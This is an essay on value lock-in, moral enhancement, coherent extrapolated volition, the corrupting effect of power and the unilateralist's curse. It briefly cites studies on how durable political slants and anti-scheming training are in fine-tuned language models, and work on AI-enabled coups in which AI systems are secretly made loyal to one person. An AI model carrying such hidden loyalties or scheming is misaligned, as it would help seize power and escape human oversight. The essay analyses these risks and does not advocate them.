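In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a political slant and then tried to remove it. They used survey questions on which most American Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They trained eleven versions of a Llama model on mixtures of those answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic in steps of ten percentage points. On questions where a version's answer matched either party's, the most Republican version never gave the Democratic answer, and the most Democratic version gave it 99 per cent of the time.

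A second round of fine-tuning on a mixture that was between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic could bring every version back to an even split. When Liu and colleagues used DPO with a balanced mixture instead, the versions stayed close to where they had started. With some sequences that included another method, GRPO, no mixture could bring certain versions back to balance. A developer would welcome this persistence if they had given the model good values, but not if they had made a mistake.

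Other findings are mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites one experiment in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further training, and another in which a small share of conflicting data erased what a model had learned. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simulated learners learned to follow a rule, then trained in a different setting that rewarded breaking it. At one learning rate, their probability of breaking the rule rose from below 0.7 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Learners that kept replaying their earlier lessons still followed the rule almost every time.

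### Moral enhancement and the freedom to fall

Values that never change are only as good as they were at the start. Persson and Savulescu think that human values are not good enough, and that the danger grows as knowledge does. In Carter and Gordon's account of this argument, a small minority of people would like to cause nuclear or biological destruction on a huge scale, and doing harm of that size is far easier than doing enough good to make up for it. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give that minority the means sooner. Persson and Savulescu conclude that cognitive enhancement should not go ahead without moral enhancement, which they regard as urgent and probably obligatory.

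Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. If 1,000 people have the means, there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that any of them would do it. If 100 million people have the means, about 100 of them would, and moral enhancement that reformed half of those 100 would still leave 50. It would therefore have to reach nearly everyone, including the people least likely to volunteer.

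Harris doubts that harm is so much easier than benefit, and offers the eradication of smallpox as a counterexample. His better-known objection takes from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that people must be free to fall, and argues that they act autonomously only if they could have done wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that a person with stronger sympathies would still choose how to act, and for the same reasons as naturally kind people. Some people already find it almost impossible to be cruel, and no one thinks this makes them less free.

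The reply is convincing for a mild drug that people take willingly, but such a drug would probably not stop the 100 people who matter most. Persson and Savulescu have also discussed an imaginary "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the intentions of anyone about to commit a murder. Harris's objection is much stronger against this machine. Even so, a murder takes away all of the victim's freedom, so someone who cares about freedom might not reject the machine just because it restricts freedom.

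### Flawed people choosing, changed people judging

The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton, whom Carter and Gordon quote, found a dilemma in Persson and Savulescu's position. Scientists who continue their research into enhancement add to the knowledge that could destroy humanity, but stopping means giving up hope of the moral progress that might save it.

Choosing an improvement is circular in a similar way. People whose moral judgement is poor enough to need enhancing must use that judgement to decide what counts as enhancement. A society that valued obedience too highly would develop a drug to make people more obedient, and the people who took it would then judge the result and probably approve of it.

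The philosopher L. A. Paul examined choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She asks readers to imagine that they can become vampires. All their friends have already done it and say they would never go back, but those friends now have a vampire's tastes. Nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and becoming one changes what a person wants. Paul thinks having a first child is a real-life example. Bostrom makes a related point about someone who doesn't much like children but expects to love her own.

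Paul suggests that people may reasonably choose a life-changing experience because they want to discover who they will become. That may be a good enough reason to have a child, but redesigning the human race for the same reason would be reckless.

People could reduce the circularity by trying a treatment on a few volunteers, making it reversible, and consulting both people who had stopped taking it and people who were still taking it. They could also proceed in small steps and get everybody's approval before each one. But many small steps can lead to a result that the people who took the first one would have hated. Giving those people a permanent veto would prevent this, though it would also stop their descendants from correcting their mistakes.

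Some of the mistakes in human values may be very old. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of these values in a way that discredits them. For example, people may favour their relatives over strangers because this helped their ancestors' genes to spread, rather than because relatives matter more. Dale and Saad think that anyone who wants AI to act on human values has to deal with these arguments. This will be difficult because natural selection also shaped the judgement people would use to identify the defective values.

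### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", proposed in 2004, is an attempt to improve on people's present values without asking anyone to say in advance what is good. In his simplest example, a man called Fred has to choose between two boxes and wants the diamond in one of them. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known.

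Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI do something similar for humanity. It would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. The AI would treat a bad-tempered man who wished he were patient as the patient man he wanted to be. This reduces the circularity, because the AI would correct people by their own standards.

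But somebody has to choose the procedure. The result might depend on which arguments people heard first, or on how far the AI carried the process. One of Carlsmith's readers points out in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* that people do not have their values "written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls". To find a person's values at all, the AI would have to decide, for example, what to do when she says one thing on Monday and another on Friday.

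Carlsmith raises a more serious worry in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful agent with almost the right aims could produce a worthless future. For example, an agent that cared about everything people care about except avoiding boredom might repeat the same excellent experience for them forever. Carlsmith asks whether people's values, after careful reflection, would differ from one another by at least that much.

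The blogger Scott Alexander likens moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then separate. Under nearly all of these theories, it is good to give to charity and bad to steal from the poor. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, agree on most things with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. For example, both would relieve a patient's pain. But if they could do what they liked with a galaxy, classical utilitarians would fill it with happy minds, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

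One reason to expect humans to agree in the end is that they have similar bodies, genes and upbringings. Carlsmith replies that nobody has shown these similarities to be enough, and calls the expectation a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He then takes the suspicion that values will diverge to an absurd conclusion, in which a man decides that only he can be trusted with the future and that he must seize it immediately, in case a good book or indigestion changes his values. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks plenty of people would do far better with the universe than a machine that only maximized paperclips.

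One commenter defends ordinary human decency by arguing that Alice's normal choices don't tend to make Bob, a stranger, worse off, even by Bob's own standards. He thinks they would if Alice could rearrange the galaxies. This seems right, and it means that the more any one person can do, the more closely people's values need to agree. As another commenter remembers Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would check whether people's extrapolated wishes cohered and shut itself down if they didn't. That would stop it from imposing one group's values on everyone else, but people would have to settle their differences without its help.

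### When stability preserves mistakes

Lock-in is a state in which certain values or rulers can no longer be displaced. Death has been one of the main obstacles to it, because tyrants die, their heirs have different aims, and parents rarely pass on all their opinions to their children. Transhumanists hope to end ageing, and AI systems need not age. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to store a detailed account of almost any set of values without loss, and to build institutions that faithfully pursued those values for millions of years or more. Error correction that would protect a good agent's values from gradual corruption would preserve a bad agent's values just as well.

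If people in 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal almost everywhere. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that its abolition was far from inevitable. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he suggests that AI and space settlement could give this century's prevailing values an unusually lasting influence.

Lock-in could also happen without anybody planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, proposes that language models learn opinions from people, who then learn them back from the models, until the opinions of both become hard to change. The paper reports that in records of GPT use, the variety of ideas fell suddenly and lastingly after new versions came out. This fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, because the users and their reasons for using the models may have changed at the same time.

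Liu and colleagues found another way that a mistake could spread unnoticed. They had politically slanted models answer questions unrelated to politics, including school math problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the slant in every combination the team tried. A developer who used one AI to train the next might pass on a bias that nobody had detected.

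Whether stability is desirable depends on how good a society's values already are and how well it corrects itself. Suppose that in each century a society with good values has a 10 per cent chance of losing them, and a society with bad values has a 30 per cent chance of reforming. In the long run, such a society will have good values 75 per cent of the time (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75). It would do better to make its present values permanent only if it was more than 75 per cent sure that they were good. If reform and corruption were equally likely, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

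People can feel more than 75 per cent sure of almost anything, and those most certain of their values are not always the best judges of them. A society that keeps its values open can also settle them later, when it knows more, which is the hope behind the long reflection. But the calculation assumes that a bad period always leaves room for reform, and a group with terrible values might make them permanent during one bad century. A society that wanted to keep learning would have to prevent that, so it would need at least one commitment it would not reconsider and enough power to enforce it.

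## Who would hold the power

Whoever enforced such a commitment would hold power over everyone who disagreed with it. Readers can easily miss this when writers say that "humanity" is gaining control over nature, because the word suggests that everyone gains it together. C. S. Lewis (1943), in *The Abolition of Man*, denied that this ever happens. He begins with a man dying of tuberculosis who remarked that mankind had nature "whacked". Lewis admired the man's spirit but asked who had won.

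Lewis argues that man's power over nature is really the power of some people over others "with Nature as its instrument". His examples are the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. A man can fly only if other people agree to sell him a ticket. He can also be a target of the bombs that aeroplanes drop and the propaganda that radio stations broadcast. With contraceptives, people now alive decide whether later people will exist, and they could also use them to breed the kind of descendants they prefer. Better morals might stop people misusing their inventions, but Lewis thinks some people would still have power over others. Even under a world state, he says, a government would have power over its people and a majority over minorities.

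Earlier generations would also have power over later ones. So far, each generation has shaped the next and then lost much of its influence when its children rebelled. But if one generation learned to give its descendants any character it liked, everyone born afterwards would be weaker, however advanced their machines, because that generation would already have decided how they would use those machines. Even within the dominant generation, Lewis expects a few hundred planners to decide for billions of people.

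In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith accepts that new tools often give some people new ways to dominate others. But he thinks C. S. Lewis groups together very different things, such as selling a man a flight and bombing him. The total amount of power can also grow. If two sisters in different towns get telephones, each gains an ability and neither loses anything to the other.

The second step of Lewis's argument concerns the planners, whom he calls conditioners. Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children, but they passed on a morality that they believed applied to themselves too. Lewis calls this morality the Tao, and he thinks cultures all over the world have recognised it. He compares these teachers to old birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, because they would regard conscience as something to manufacture in other people,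 in whatever form they chose. They could not consult their own sense of duty when deciding whether people should keep having one, because they would regard it as one more product of causes they now control. They would have only "I want" to guide them, and their motives would come from "heredity, digestion, the weather", so natural impulses would be ruling everyone at the moment when people finally conquered nature.

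Lewis insists that he is not assuming the conditioners would be wicked. He thinks that people who completely understood and controlled the sources of their values would have no good reason left to do one thing rather than another. If he is right, the short argument for ending restraint fails, because its defenders expect knowledge to remove only a reason for caution.

### A reply from someone without the Tao

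Carlsmith doubts that there is an objective moral law, which Lewis calls the Tao, although he does not rule it out. He points out that even if life without one would be terrible, that is not evidence that one exists. Lewis's argument also condemns too many people. If anyone who influences another person's values without the authority of the Tao is a poultry-keeper, and there is no Tao, then every mother who teaches her son to share his toys is a poultry-keeper. She can't avoid this by asking what he really values, because a small child does not yet have settled values for her to respect.

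Carlsmith then considers someone who could change her own values at will. She knows that her love of beauty is a fact about her brain, and that she could replace it with a love of rocks and cruelty. She refuses, just as a generous woman would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to the poor. Lewis would object that she is using her present values to judge themselves. Carlsmith answers that she has nothing else to judge them by, and that she is confused only if she thinks she is consulting something outside herself.

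Carlsmith's reply seems to answer the charge that the conditioners would have no grounds for acting, but it is less reassuring for the rest of us. A conditioner who loved cruelty could refuse to become kind for the same sort of reason, and the reply does not show that he would be mistaken.

Carlsmith also denies that people would be slaves if someone else had chosen their values. He imagines being able to create either Alice, who cares only about making paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and will be glad to be alive. Creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain. When Bob later chooses joy over paperclips, nobody is forcing him. A man exactly like Bob who came about by chance would have the same thoughts and make the same choice, so it would be odd to call only one of them free.

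A tyrant could create a free and contented population. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime and none with any complaint. In another essay, he responds to Robin Hanson, who had asked whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith says that almost anyone is glad to have the values they end up with, and that even people who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad nobody had stopped their ancestors from producing them. So future people's approval of whoever designed them can't show that the designer acted well.

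Carlsmith shares much of Lewis's concern. He thinks people who can reshape others should keep following their existing norms about influence. It matters whether the other person consents, understands what may happen and is free to leave, and also how the influence works. He is happy for strangers to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. Even if there were a true morality, that would not entitle anyone to force it into other people's heads, because "the process still matters". He would, however, fire a dart containing a drug that makes people permanently kind if that were the only way to stop a Nazi who was about to shoot five children, though he would not fire it at a law-abiding woman who spends her days stacking boxes of paperclips in her garden.

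The conditioners could also decline to choose. Carlsmith does not think this is obviously better, since natural selection, accident and other people would then determine what later generations valued. But he thinks our civilisation is nowhere near ready to make these choices, and that whoever makes them will need a process that is fair, inclusive and politically legitimate, as well as wise.

### Whether power corrupts

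Lewis says he is not talking about corruption, but most people who fear powerful rulers are. If the historian Lord Acton was right that power tends to corrupt, technology that makes people more powerful will also tend to corrupt them. Technology would then remove one of the weaknesses in the short argument while adding to the other.

In a well-known 1972 experiment, the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 students to act as managers. Half could raise or cut workers' pay, transfer them and dismiss them, while the others could only use persuasion. The workers were fictitious, and he gave both groups of managers the same output. Managers with the extra powers tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and preferred to keep them at a distance. They also tended to attribute the workers' efforts to their own use of power. With only about 14 people in each group, the experiment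 needed repeating, but direct replications are hard to find. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does power corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), an undergraduate thesis, attempted one.

In an experiment described on an LSE blog, researchers made employees feel powerful on some working days. The employees reported treating their colleagues more abusively on those days than on ordinary ones. They also reported more rudeness from their colleagues, so they may simply have been quicker to notice bad behaviour. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) put participants in charge of either one follower or three and let them divide real money. Leaders with three followers used less principled moral reasoning than leaders with one.

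The effect of power seems to depend on the person. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment with about a hundred students, which measured their "moral identity", or how important being moral is to how they see themselves. The students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve their own chance of winning a prize, but if the group took too many, nobody would win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

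*Out of Control!?* discusses one explanation, that power makes people act on the dispositions they already have more than it corrupts them. That would help Persson and Savulescu's case, because strengthening people's moral motives would then make it safer to give them power. But the students' essays involved only a very mild form of power, and psychologists have failed to reproduce many well-known effects of brief prompts like these. Powerful people may also be bad judges of which group they belong to. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review of the research, reports that people with power often don't realize they are violating basic principles of fairness.

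It may also matter whether the power is over other people or over one's own life. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) describes three studies, in Poland and the United States, by the psychologists Aleksandra Cichocka, Aleksandra Cislak and their colleagues. People who had power over others tended to be more aggressive and exploitative, whereas a sense of personal control was associated with the opposite tendencies. High office usually brings both, which may be why its effects look so mixed. Many enhancements that transhumanists want, such as a longer life or a better memory, would mainly increase personal control. If the finding holds up, it is a reason to worry less about these enhancements and more about technologies for managing other people.

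None of these experiments closely resembles the situation of a ruler. The students had power for an hour, over strangers or people who did not exist, while a researcher watched. A dictator may rule for forty years, surrounded by people who are afraid to contradict him. Experiments can show that a little power changes some people's behaviour slightly, and in which direction, but a difference of two points cannot be used to predict the effects of absolute power. The experiments also leave out how people come to rule, because the experimenter hands out power at random. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* mentions a German comparison of 76 prisoners convicted of serious white-collar crimes with 150 managers who were not in prison. The prisoners were more narcissistic, but their jobs may not have made them so.

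Selection could do a lot of damage even if power corrupted nobody. Suppose one person in twenty would abuse great power and such people are four times as likely as others to obtain it. They would then make up about 17 per cent of rulers.

### When everyone means well

In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy farmer called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Although everyone else had left Australia without rabbits, one person was enough to change that.

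Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that people can cause harm this way even when all of them are unselfish and careful. Suppose several people can each take an action that would be harmful, and each acts only if he thinks it would do good. Their estimates of its value are right on average, but some are too high and some too low. The harm occurs if even one person overestimates the value enough to act. If each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. When *p* is 10 per cent, this chance is 41 per cent for five people and 88 per cent for twenty.

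Better judgement helps, but giving the technology to more people can cancel the benefit. If each person's chance of error fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one error among five people would drop from 41 per cent to about 5 per cent. It would be back at 41 per cent once about 52 people could act.

Someone who knows about the curse can allow for it. The winner of an auction is likely to be whoever most overestimated what the item was worth, so a sensible bidder offers less than his own estimate. In the same way, a person who seems to be alone in favour of a risky act should ask what it would mean if he were the most optimistic of those who could do it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high his estimate should be before he acts, in a simple case where the act is as likely to be good as bad and estimates are typically off by one unit. If two people could act, each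 should do so only if his estimate is above 0.54. If four could, the threshold rises to 1.

People can also disagree but abide by a joint decision, a policy that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because the decision would no longer fall to whoever was most optimistic. A majority vote is better. If five people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a harmful act, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that three or more of them will do so. Requiring everybody to agree would make harmful acts even rarer, but it would also block more good ones. If each person had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a good act, there would be a 41 per cent chance that someone blocked it.

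These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same AI adviser and it was wrong, they might all be wrong together. Even without a vote, the chance of a harmful act could then fall from 41 per cent to 10 per cent, but voting would not reduce it further.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support their advice. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone ignoring their contemporaries' opinion. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the officials who could have leaked them would presumably have opposed doing so. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones, and that people in the past were too deferential, so a bias towards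 acting alone helped to correct for this. Both suggestions are plausible but hard to test. A better reason not to rely on the historical record is that most dissidents in it could not have destroyed very much. If Ellsberg had been wrong, for example, other people could have argued with him afterwards.

The curse is a reason for restraint only if the people who could act sometimes make mistakes. It is unusually hard to escape, though, because one person's wisdom is not enough if nineteen others can do the same thing and only one of them has to be wrong.

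### At another's mercy

In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald dotes on his wife Nora and gives her almost everything she asks for, though the law of the time would have let him refuse nearly all of it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who uses the example in *Just Freedom* (2014), thinks Nora is not free, even when Torvald does exactly what she wants. Pettit is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a theory of liberty with roots in ancient Rome. In his earlier book *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom means not being subject to anyone who can interfere in one's choices as he pleases. By this definition, a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still not free.

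If Pettit is right, wisdom and kindness are not enough to make unlimited power acceptable. People living at the Lord of Dark's mercy, for example, would still have grounds for complaint despite his good intentions. This looks like an independent reason for restraint, because their complaint doesn't depend on anyone being flawed.

But Nora's position may trouble us only because Torvald might change, as he does in the play. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere. A slave who has to flatter his master to be left alone has lost the option of being rude without interference. If the master would certainly never interfere, whatever the slave did, they would say the slave had lost no freedom. On their view the reason is conditional after all, since it depends on how likely the powerful are to behave badly.

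The ruler of the galaxy is a purer test than Torvald. Suppose she knows everything, wishes her subjects well and cannot change, and her subjects know this. They have no reason to fear or flatter her, but I would still expect many of them to object. Similarly, if a father had a legal right to annul his adult son's marriage, the son might reasonably ask him to give up that right, even if he were certain his father would never use it, because his father should not be able to make that decision.

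That reaction supports Pettit, though not conclusively. People form their attitudes in a world where nobody is completely reliable, and may be unable to set that experience aside when they imagine a ruler who is. The objection also seems weaker in her case than in Torvald's. If she could save a million lives only by keeping a power she was certain never to abuse, few people would tell her to give it up. So domination may be an independent reason, but without danger of abuse it is probably not strong enough to outweigh everything else.

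Another difficulty is that domination may be inescapable. The philosopher Thomas Simpson has argued that in any society, enough people could get together to overpower any one person. If that possibility alone counts as domination, everyone is dominated. Pettit can say that good laws and alert citizens make such a conspiracy unlikely, but then he seems to be relying on probability, as Carter and Kramer do.

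Pettit thinks a government can tax people without dominating them as long as they control how it uses that power, through elections, courts and the right to protest. His objection is therefore to unchecked power over other people, and hardly applies to control over rivers or diseases when nobody can turn that control against anyone. The ruler could satisfy him by accepting a court that could overrule her. But if she could dismiss the judges whenever she liked, her subjects would still depend on her goodwill, so she would have to give up some power permanently.

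### Boundaries

People also refrain from interfering with others whose aims they think are foolish. Carlsmith gives the example of a neighbour with a dull hobby. You may be sure that he would enjoy something else more, and that the materials in his back garden could be better used, but you don't climb over the fence and rearrange them, because the garden is his. He may not torture anyone in it, but within such limits he does not have to show that he is using it well.

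Carlsmith argues that killing people, stealing from them and overthrowing their governments are wrong in themselves, even if the person doing it would fill the universe with something wonderful. He thinks discussions of advanced AI often neglect this part of ethics. In the usual story, an AI that wants to make paperclips kills everyone to use their atoms, and the obvious complaint is that paperclips are worthless. A utilitarian with the same abilities might replace existing people with happier ones, which would be just as violent.

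Carlsmith gives two kinds of reason for respecting boundaries. The first is that we can care about other people's aims for their sake, or think they are entitled to some space of their own. The second is that boundaries let people with different values cooperate and avoid fighting. The second reason depends on a balance of power. Hanson expects laws and social pressure to keep future AIs peaceful, as they do humans, but Carlsmith doubts that these would still restrain AIs that had most of the hard power. The same doubt applies to people. A ruler with no rivals does not need to respect boundaries to avoid a fight, so only the first reason could restrain her.

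This makes boundaries much like Le Guin's rule about the pebble, with both conditional and independent reasons behind them. As power becomes more unequal, the practical reason weakens and more depends on whether the strong actually care. It is also unclear where boundaries should lie when there is something new to divide. People have long experience with gardens and national borders, but none with dividing galaxies. People who respect boundaries also need some protection from those who do not. A reader who admires Carlsmith's *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) objects to the suggestion that niceness and boundaries could be the basis of a practical response to the danger from AI, arguing that "no such viable plan exists".

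### Spreading power or pooling it

Until now, even the most powerful rulers have needed many people to obey them. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on the crowds mutinied instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They worry that a head of state or company executive could have AI systems that are loyal to him personally, or secretly build such loyalty into systems that other people use, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. If DeCelles and colleagues are right that power brings out good character in some people and bad character in others, it has been fortunate that rulers needed help from many different people, some of whom would refuse.

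*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how ordinary people could lose influence without anybody seizing power. Governments look after citizens partly because they need taxes and labour, and companies depend on workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, these institutions would have less reason to respond to people. Voters might keep all their formal rights but have less influence over what governments do.

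One remedy is to give the technology to as many people as possible. The Transhumanist Declaration leans this way in calling for wide personal choice over enhancement. Wide access would reduce the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe, because no small group would have a monopoly and people could better defend themselves. But it would make the unilateralist's curse worse. The best policy probably depends on the technology. If a million people can make vaccines at home, one careless person does limited harm, but one may cause a catastrophe if they can make new viruses. Many technologies can be used both to protect people and to harm them, as Lewis's aeroplane could.

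Another remedy is to let everyone take part in the decision, but it is hard to say who "everyone" is. Bostrom and colleagues consider a vote among those able to carry out a risky act, who are usually easy to identify. But this would leave out the millions of people the act might affect. It would also leave out anyone who considered developing the technology and decided against it, so the voters would be unusually enthusiastic. They also wonder whether a country should get a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result.

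Later generations cannot vote. Carlsmith notes that even if everyone alive helped settle the values of the future, they would be a tiny group compared with the people who had to live with the result. He thinks the same is true of coherent extrapolated volition, which would draw on the wishes of people alive when the AI was built. The present generation can reduce the problem by deciding as little as possible for its successors, although it cannot avoid deciding which of them will exist.

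Bostrom has argued for a much more centralised remedy. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. It could stop arms races, and nobody could defy it by releasing something dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would certainly have used one, and civilisation could hardly have survived without extremely effective policing. He suspects that a future invention might be like that, and suggests that surviving it may require stronger global governance and perhaps very intrusive surveillance, though he does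 not present these as policies to adopt today.

A singleton would remove the unilateralist's curse, since nobody could act against its decision. By the earlier figures, one ruler with a 10 per cent chance of error is safer than five people acting separately, who have a 41 per cent chance, but more dangerous than five people who vote. So the curse is a reason to make some decisions jointly, but not to prefer a single ruler to a council. It also doesn't cover rulers who are selfish or cruel. Bostrom warns that if a singleton went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it. Refugees would have no foreign country to flee to, and there would be no rival system to show people that they could live differently.

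Pettit would judge such an authority mainly by whether its subjects could remove it. But a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A constitution might let voters replace the officials while the world order continued, as citizens of a country can change their government without dissolving the state. This would work only if the officials could not use their surveillance and weapons against the voters. They would need enough power to stop any small group from secretly building a dangerous weapon, but not enough to stop a large group from organising to remove them.
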